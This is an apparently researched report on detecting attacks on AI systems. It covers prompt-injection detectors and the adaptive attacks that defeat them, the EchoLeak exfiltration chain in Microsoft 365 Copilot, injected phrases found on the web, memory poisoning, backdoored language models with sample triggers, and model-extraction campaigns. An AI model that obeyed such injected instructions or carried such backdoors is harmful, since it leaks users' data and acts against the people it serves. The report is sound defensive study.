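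In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples, according to their slides. (The NIST taxonomy's summary of the study gives 4,600.) Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Some of the attackers' cropping and blurring tricks had been known for decades. The researchers found no sign of gradient calculations, which are used in research to work out how each small change to an input would affect the model's score. But they acknowledge in their poster that real attackers may use them, though researchers can't yet prove it.

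Few companies have let researchers study evasion this closely, but the sample leaves out the most successful attacks. Analysts see only pages with middling scores, so they never see a page that the detector confidently scored as harmless, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for. The study shows that simple tricks can make a modern detector uncertain, but not what methods attackers used on the pages it missed.

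The total is also easy to misread as a count of deliberate attacks on the detector. Draganovic and colleagues refer to more than 9,000 "evasions" in one month, and all of these pages may have been phishing. But Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes in web pages that its developers could not have predicted. A phisher who happens to use a new page design is attacking the page's visitors, and may not know that a model is examining it.

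When the detector misses a page, the company depends on users to notice and report it. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past a commercial detector's stricter threshold, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most participants recognised the poorly made pages, but some of the better ones fooled nearly everyone, including people who worked in IT. Users are therefore least likely to report the attacks that are hardest to spot.

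### Screening text for injected instructions

In case E, suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's messages, including the one with the hidden instruction. The assistant sends the customer records to the attacker and gives the employee an ordinary summary.

A company may detect a prompt injection if it uses a detector that screens text for them. Many of these detectors are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including four such detectors. Jailbreaks are prompts that users write to make a model break its developer's rules.

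Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. In one method, a language model proposed variants of an injection, a program scored how well each one worked, and the best became the starting point for the next round. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The next table shows how often their automated attacks succeeded against defences meant to stop prompt injection.

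| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's task in the prompt | Over 95% |
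| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |

The tests differed between defences, so the table is not a reliable ranking. But the adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than a standard set of fixed attacks, whose success rate was as low as 1% for the two prompting methods and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Jailbreak defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one that adds a protective prompt and 100% against one that retrains the model.

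Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages. One note claimed that company policy required the assistant to delete a temporary file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. Nothing in the note told the assistant to ignore its instructions. Whether the note is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether the policy exists, which a detector can't determine from the text alone. A detector strict enough to flag such notes would also flag a lot of genuine mail, and false alarms are already a serious problem when attacks are rare.

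MELON tries to get around this by checking what the assistant does. It runs the assistant normally and records its tool calls, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the assistant makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the returned material. In case E, the assistant might try to send out the customer records again, although the second request only asked for a summary. The method assumes that the injection works in both runs. An attacker who knows the design can write an injection that takes effect only in the normal run, and some of the automated attacks did this by chance.

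People were better than the automated search at finding attacks. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants collectively succeeded every time. They also got 123 injections past the detectors in the strictest setting.

These results do not measure how often criminals get past a detector. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their automated search had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal emailing a company gets no such score, but he could practise on his own copy of a publicly available detector such as PromptGuard. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

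Vendors may have improved their products since these 2025 tests, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem a company can solve and move on from.

### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security firm Aim Labs showed that something like case E could happen in a widely used product. It found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could steal data by sending an email, without the victim clicking on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

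*EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an attack on Microsoft Copilot got past several safeguards. Microsoft had a classifier to block injected instructions, but the attacker could word an email so that it seemed harmless. The instructions in the email made Copilot put private data into a web address. Another safeguard, meant to remove dangerous links, missed those written in a different format. The victim's browser then automatically loaded an image from the address, which sent the data out. Browser security rules should have blocked the request, but it went through a Microsoft domain that they allowed.

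A security team would see three events that look normal: the company received an email with no malware attached, an employee used Copilot, and a browser requested an image through a trusted Microsoft domain. To recognise the attack, an investigator would have to connect the three and know what the email had made Copilot do.

There is no public evidence that criminals used EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it. This is only weak evidence that they did not, because the traces of an attack would look ordinary. A thorough check would require searching old emails, Copilot's records and web traffic at every company that used the product, and many companies would have deleted some of these records.

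The catalogue entry therefore shows that the flaw existed, but not how many victims it had, if any. Pustozerova and colleagues list similar entries for other AI products, including ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and a flaw in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Researchers can demonstrate such a flaw on a test account, but to find out whether anyone else has exploited it, they would need records that belong to the vendor and its customers.

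### Prompt injections on the public web

Researchers can search web pages for injections, but not private mailboxes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

Researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. They used automatic grouping and manual review to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million, across 285 hosts. Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, supplied another 3,312.

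Few of these injections resemble the one in case E. Website operators placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 18% came from people who supplied content such as job postings, and only 2% from users who posted material such as comments. Across all three sources, roughly 4,000 injections were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, so human visitors would not normally see them.

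Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by having 13 language models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. When the researchers preserved more of the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These trials measured whether existing injections could disrupt a summary. An attacker who tailored an injection to a particular company's assistant might succeed more often.

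In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl, which adds between two and three billion pages a month. Google looked for popular injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections tried to steal data, and others tried to delete files from the user's machine, but these were mostly simple experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Google did not find significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint published further examples in the same week.

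Google repeated its search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The increase could also reflect more people experimenting on their own websites. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

Both searches began with known phrases, which biases them towards crude attacks. The fake company policy that got past a detector in Nasr and colleagues' tests contained no such phrase, so a similar note on a web page would probably escape both searches. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and would never contain an email sent to a single company. When researchers do find a malicious page, they can see only what its author wanted an AI system to do. They would need logs from a company or its provider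 to learn whether that company's assistant read the page and obeyed.

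## Detecting data poisoning

In case B, suppose the customer is a lender that buys a million records of past loan applications and trains a model on them to approve or reject new ones. The supplier has added 500 invented records. In each, an applicant with poor finances asks for an amount ending in 137 and repays the loan in full. The model learns to approve anyone who asks for such an amount, and the supplier can sell the secret to people who do not intend to repay.

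The best evidence of the tampering is the supplier's original file, which the lender never sees. The lender receives the altered file, merges it with its own data, removes duplicates and converts everything to one format. Unless it labels each record with its source, it can no longer separate the supplier's records from the rest. Training then turns the records into numerical parameters. Each parameter depends on many records, so nobody can tell by inspecting the parameters which records caused a particular behavior. Once the model works, the lender may delete the purchased data to save space or comply with data protection law.

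If poisoned training data makes a lender's model approve loans for amounts ending in 137, a year may pass before anyone requests such an amount. When someone does, the lender sees only another bad loan. If an analyst later becomes suspicious, the records may be gone, the supplier may have closed, and the application log may have expired.

### Why test scores look normal

Before using the model, the lender checks its accuracy on applications whose outcome it knows. Let *C* be the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, *T* its accuracy on applications that contain the trigger, and *q* the share of test applications that contain it. Then

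measured accuracy = (1 − *q*)*C* + *qT*

Honest customers usually ask for round sums, so suppose one application in 100,000 happens to request a sum ending in 137. Even if the model gets all of those wrong, its measured accuracy falls by at most 0.001 percentage points. A test on 10,000 applications would usually contain no trigger.

The lender might instead test the model on records it set aside from the supplier's file. About five of every 10,000 would be poisoned. The model approves these applicants, who are falsely recorded as having repaid, so the test counts the five approvals as correct and the backdoor slightly improves the model's score.

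*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a similar example with a small language model. The model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. The backdoor works nearly every time the trigger is present, and the model otherwise answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before the poisoning.

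### How little poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few poisoned documents can affect a language model that learns from a very large amount of text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, each model read about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

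The researchers chose a fairly harmless behaviour that was easy to measure, in which the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at all four model sizes, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens:

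420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Poisoned documents made up about one in 620,000 tokens of the largest model's training data. For the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was about one in 29,000 (0.0035%). If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 random documents from the largest model's training data would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

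The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough for models with more than 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger. It also does not show that so few documents could plant a complicated behaviour, such as making an agent steal files in certain situations. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. After the trigger, the model complied with harmful requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

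The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Another backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training failed to remove backdoors, but they had not planted theirs during the first stage.

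### What a defender needs to look for poison

The main detection methods need different kinds of access.

| Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Searching the data for outliers | The training data |
| Tracing provenance | Records of where each part of the data came from |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The model's weights |
| Inspecting activations (the model's internal signals) | The weights, and usually some prompts that set off the backdoor |

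The lender in case B could use any of these if it kept its data and records. A company that downloads an open model usually has the weights but not the training data. A customer of a hosted model, which sends prompts over the internet and gets answers back, has neither. The customer can test the answers but has to rely on the provider for everything else.

### Searching the training data

An outlier search looks for training examples that are unlike the rest. It might catch documents full of random tokens, but a careful attacker can write examples that look normal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a set of mathematics problems and set outlier filters to flag the most unusual 2%. Most versions of the filters found no poison. The best one missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 ranges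 from 0 to 1 and combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are correct.

Knowing what to look for may not be enough either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the training data. In one setting, the defender knew only that somebody might have poisoned the data, and in another, the defender knew the exact method and target. The paper concludes that poisoning can survive such defences.

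If the lender stores a digital fingerprint of each file with its source and date, these provenance records can show that nobody altered the file after delivery. They would not reveal the poisoning in case B, because the supplier poisoned the file before delivery and the fingerprint would match. Once somebody discovers the backdoor, the records show which supplier sent the data and which other models were trained on it.

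Text from the web may be poisoned even if its source is labeled accurately. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. That is more than 1,000 times the share needed to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Searching the model for its trigger

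A defender who has only the weights can try to work out the trigger. Trying every possibility is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to repeat parts of its training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

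1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. Look for strings that recur in the results. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poison especially well, so the trigger is often among them.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt, give more predictable answers, and answer differently from usual.
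4. Rank the strings by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner does not always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models.

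Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters because most models in a public repository are presumably clean, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Test collections do not reflect this mix. In one evaluation in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), about half of the 125 language models had backdoors.

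The scanner's false alarms are easier to check than alerts about single inputs, because the scanner supplies a suspected trigger that an engineer can try. But a string that makes a model misbehave may not have been planted. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of finding triggers on roughly 800 backdoored models. Three methods that searched for harmful prompts found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

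A much simpler method did better. It tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, and an auditor could not be sure that their own list included it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though they noticed that poisoned models could become unusually easy to jailbreak, which might prompt a closer look.

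Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short outputs to test the assumption behind Microsoft's scanner that a model will reveal its trigger. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This is evidence against the assumption in one model, but it doesn't show that the scanner fails, because the researchers used a single sampling setting rather than the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

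Microsoft (2026) recommends its scanner as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model files, so it does not work on a hosted model that customers can reach only through an interface. It also covers only language models similar to GPT, so it would not help a lender whose model reads tables of numbers.

### Waiting for the trigger to appear

Other detectors run while the model is in use and look for signs that a backdoor has just been triggered. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations down into simpler features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But they could compare the two kinds of prompt because they knew the triggers, and an auditor who does not know the trigger usually cannot. *Compositional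 Threat Analysis* cites more encouraging work, in which detectors built from general examples, without the trigger, detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

A provider could also check for backdoors with little extra computation by monitoring speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor is triggered, the large model's output differs from the draft model's predictions, so it rejects more of them. In the main experiments in *SpecGuard* (2026), at most 0.3% of triggered queries had acceptance rates that looked normal. Most false alarms came from queries with short answers. The method can fail if the draft model has the same backdoor, which could happen if both models were trained on the same poisoned data.

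Some detectors examine only a model's answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that compares the meaning of a model's answers with a baseline. It caught 85% of backdoor responses with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 92.5%. Those figures imply that half of the test cases were backdoor responses. All the test cases came from one model, so the detector might work less well on others.

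None of these detectors can raise a true alarm before someone uses the trigger, which in case B took a year.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A dishonest company that trains the model itself can hide a backdoor much better than a supplier who controls only some of the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly.

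Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h′* the backdoored one. A test *D* examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time,

|Pr[*D*(*h′*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]| is negligible.

No feasible test can tell the two models apart noticeably better than guessing, where "feasible" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the person running the test can see.

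The first construction works for any model and applies to a bank that can only send applications to the model and read its decisions. It relies on digital signatures, codes that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a hidden check to the model. If small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amounts, form a valid signature, the model reverses its decision. As long as nobody can forge signatures, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree.

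In the second result, the bank has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training, and it still cannot detect the backdoor. The trainer follows the training procedure correctly, on the right data, but chooses random numbers that contain a hidden pattern. For one type of model, finding the pattern would mean solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another, it would mean solving the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. Cryptographers believe both problems are infeasible to solve, but nobody has proved it. The models are far simpler than modern language models, so the result does not show that somebody could hide a backdoor this well in a chatbot.

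The theorem does not cover case B, where the attacker supplies data and the customer does the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave statistical traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit for attackers who can plant the trigger only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn to recognise it by repeating the training. If the trigger is too complicated to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

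This is less helpful to the lender than it sounds, because a defender must already have examples of the trigger, which Kaneko notes usually come from deliberate testing or from investigations after an incident. The proof is also about reconstructing the rule that sets off the backdoor, not about noticing that a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company may be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This would be expensive, and much harder when the bank is also paying for the trainer's expertise. Further training might damage the backdoor, but the paper shows that signature-based backdoors can survive it. The bank could also add random noise to each application to disturb the trigger,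 but it would need to know how large a change the attacker makes, and too much noise would ruin the model's ordinary decisions.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that removal without detection is sometimes provably possible, even without access to the weights. It depends on the structure of the correct answers. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input, then

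*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any *r*. A user who wants the answer for *x* can pick *r* at random, ask the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtract. Even if the attacker put a trigger in *x*, the model sees two random-looking inputs that are unlikely to contain it. Loan repayments do not follow such a neat rule, so the lender could not simply copy this method. And where it does work, the company never learns whether there was a backdoor, so it has no attack to report.

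### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and two messaging services and picked up new language from them. CNN (2016) reported that within a day it was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after "repeat after me", and some tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours of its release, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft called the episode a coordinated attack and apologised.

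Users could make Microsoft's chatbot Tay post offensive tweets by telling it to "repeat after me," which required no learning. The tweets therefore do not show how much users had changed the model, though writers often cite Tay as an example of data poisoning. Because Tay posted in public, anyone who read its tweets could see that something was wrong, and Microsoft could hardly have hidden the incident.

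A subtler attack might have gone unnoticed. If the same users had spent several months teaching Tay to praise one brand of phone, the preference would have looked harmless to readers, and Microsoft would have had little reason to investigate or apologise.

### Instructions planted in assistants' memories

Companies have since tried something similar with AI assistants. Many assistants save facts about a user and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contained instructions to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. If this worked, the assistant might recommend the company weeks later, after the user had forgotten the button.

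This attack, known as memory poisoning, is a prompt injection with a lasting effect. It does not change the model's weights, and it is easier to investigate than a backdoor because a saved memory is ordinary text that a user can read and delete. But users have to think to look, and an entry that names a real company as a reliable source may not seem suspicious.

Microsoft's security researchers noticed AI recommendation poisoning, not the people whose assistants it targeted. They came across it while studying prompt injection, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). Over 60 days, they reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some had used free software that adds buttons with such prompts to a website.

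The figures cover attempts, not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

The companies also made little effort to hide. They put their instructions in links that a mail provider could read, and used obvious words such as "remember" and "trusted source". Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain these and similar words. Like the searches for injections on the public web, this search would miss instructions that use other wording. It would also miss instructions in documents that the assistant reads. The suggested searches cover at most 30 days of raw data, while a false memory can stay in the assistant until somebody deletes it.

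## Detecting model theft

Copying a model leaves the original in place. In cases C and D, the owner's model keeps running and gives the same answers as before, so the owner can discover the theft only by noticing the copying itself or by coming across the copy later.

### How queries become a copy

Suppose the model in case C estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default, and lenders pay its owner a few cents per estimate. The competitor makes up 100,000 plausible applications, sends them through the paid interface and saves the answers. It then trains its own model *g* to agree with the owner's model *f*, for example by minimising the average squared difference over the *n* applications:

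(1/*n*) Σ (*g*(*x*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*ᵢ))²

The owner may have spent years finding out which borrowers repaid. The competitor doesn't need that history, because the answers from the owner's model already reflect it.

Detailed answers make copying cheaper. Many credit models use logistic regression, in which the probability *p* depends on a weighted sum of *k* inputs:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ + *b*

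A simple model with *k* inputs has *k* + 1 unknown parameters, and each precise answer gives the competitor one equation. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that 31 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for every parameter of such a model with 30 inputs. That is too few queries to set off a volume alert. Copying a large neural network takes far more, and the copy is only approximate.

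Even 100,000 queries from the competitor might not look unusual, because a legitimate customer could send as many. A lender might rescore its whole loan book overnight, or try the model on old applications while deciding whether to sign a contract, then never come back.

### Proof Pudding

In an early public case from 2019, security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that Proofpoint's spam filter wrote its scores into email headers. Mail programs usually hide these technical lines, but any recipient can read them. The researchers collected many scored emails and used them to train a copy of the filter's model. They could then study the copy in private to learn which features improved an email's score, and write messages that the real filter would rate favourably.

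They called the attack Proof Pudding and presented it at a hacker conference that September. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2019-20634. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes it as the catalogue's first entry for a problem caused by a machine-learning model.

Proofpoint would have had trouble detecting the copying on its own, because its filter was scoring emails as intended and the copying took place on someone else's computer. A spammer could have done the same thing and told nobody. The case became public because the people who found it wanted to report it.

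The weakness did not fit the catalogue well either. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a spam filter to make mistakes, so a missed email is not in itself a vulnerability, and that an attacker needs a great many scored examples to build a useful copy. A similar weakness in Cylance's malware detector received an official vulnerability note but no catalogue entry. Models offered only as online services are even harder to catalogue, because users cannot see which version they are using or reproduce a problem after the provider has fixed it.

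### Looking for patterns in the queries

The provider can also try to recognise extraction from the queries. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) designed an early detector, *PRADA*, for image classifiers. Extraction attacks at the time usually started from a few real images and computed many variants, each a small step away from an earlier one. PRADA looks for the unnatural spacing that this produces:

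1. For each account, keep a set of past queries, sorted by the class the model gave them.
2. When a new query arrives, measure its distance to the nearest stored query of the same class.
3. Add the query to the stored set only if that distance is large enough.
4. Once there are at least 100 distances, drop the extreme ones and test how closely the rest follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The test gives a score *W*, which is close to 1 for a good fit.
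5. Raise an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold chosen from ordinary traffic.

The distances between an honest customer's images tend to vary widely and roughly form a bell curve, while the distances between computed variants cluster around particular values. In the researchers' tests, PRADA detected every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm.

That result depended on how attackers chose their queries. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied image classifiers by sending them ordinary photographs, which lack the telltale spacing. They estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

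PRADA also examines one account at a time. If a competitor spreads 10,000 queries evenly over 200 accounts, each account sends 50, which yields too few distances for the test to run. The provider has to link the accounts before it can analyse their queries together.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI saw in 2026

Three of the largest AI companies have published accounts of extraction on this scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, which normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to write its thinking in the user's language, apparently so the attackers could collect the full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It blames such attempts on private companies and researchers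 around the world but does not name them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, accused three Chinese AI companies by name of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

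A single prompt was weak evidence of theft. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, a request a real analyst might well make. The pattern was suspicious because variants of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to US lawmakers that February. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from.

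Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity up to August. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of using a method that is much harder to recognise. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. These requests came from real people who wanted answers, so neither their wording nor their timing would have looked artificial.

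OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September. OpenAI sends its models' reasoning in an encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns the block with each later request. The attackers copied such blocks into new conversations and asked the model to decrypt them and write them out. OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of this kind from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, then found related prompts from over 15,000 users and stopped the campaign by 28 July.

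Dividing requests by accounts shows how little each account may have to do.

| Activity | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, Claude (reported in February) | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, Claude, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, Claude, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
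| Reasoning extraction, OpenAI, two days | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

Some accounts were surely much busier than these averages. But 56 requests in ten days is fewer than six a day, which an ordinary office worker could send. In OpenAI's case, a detector that needed 100 queries from one account could not have assessed the average user.

### How sure the companies can be

Large, coordinated campaigns almost certainly took place. Three competing companies describe similar methods, and independent researchers showed that the attack on encrypted reasoning was possible. Tom's Hardware reports that in tests in early July, the researchers got weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones. OpenAI confirmed that the attack paths the researchers reported to it were real.

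Outsiders have less reason to be sure who ran the campaigns. Anthropic claims "high confidence" based on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, sightings by other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. It also saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This evidence is more convincing than the volume of requests alone, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it used the same post to argue for export controls.

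OpenAI was more cautious about who was involved and gave less evidence. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it did not know whether all the users belonged to one operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence and declined to share more "for security reasons". Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and China has rejected the wider accusations.

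The request counts also don't measure how much the attackers gained, since a competitor that collects a million answers may throw most of them away. OpenAI called the extraction attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

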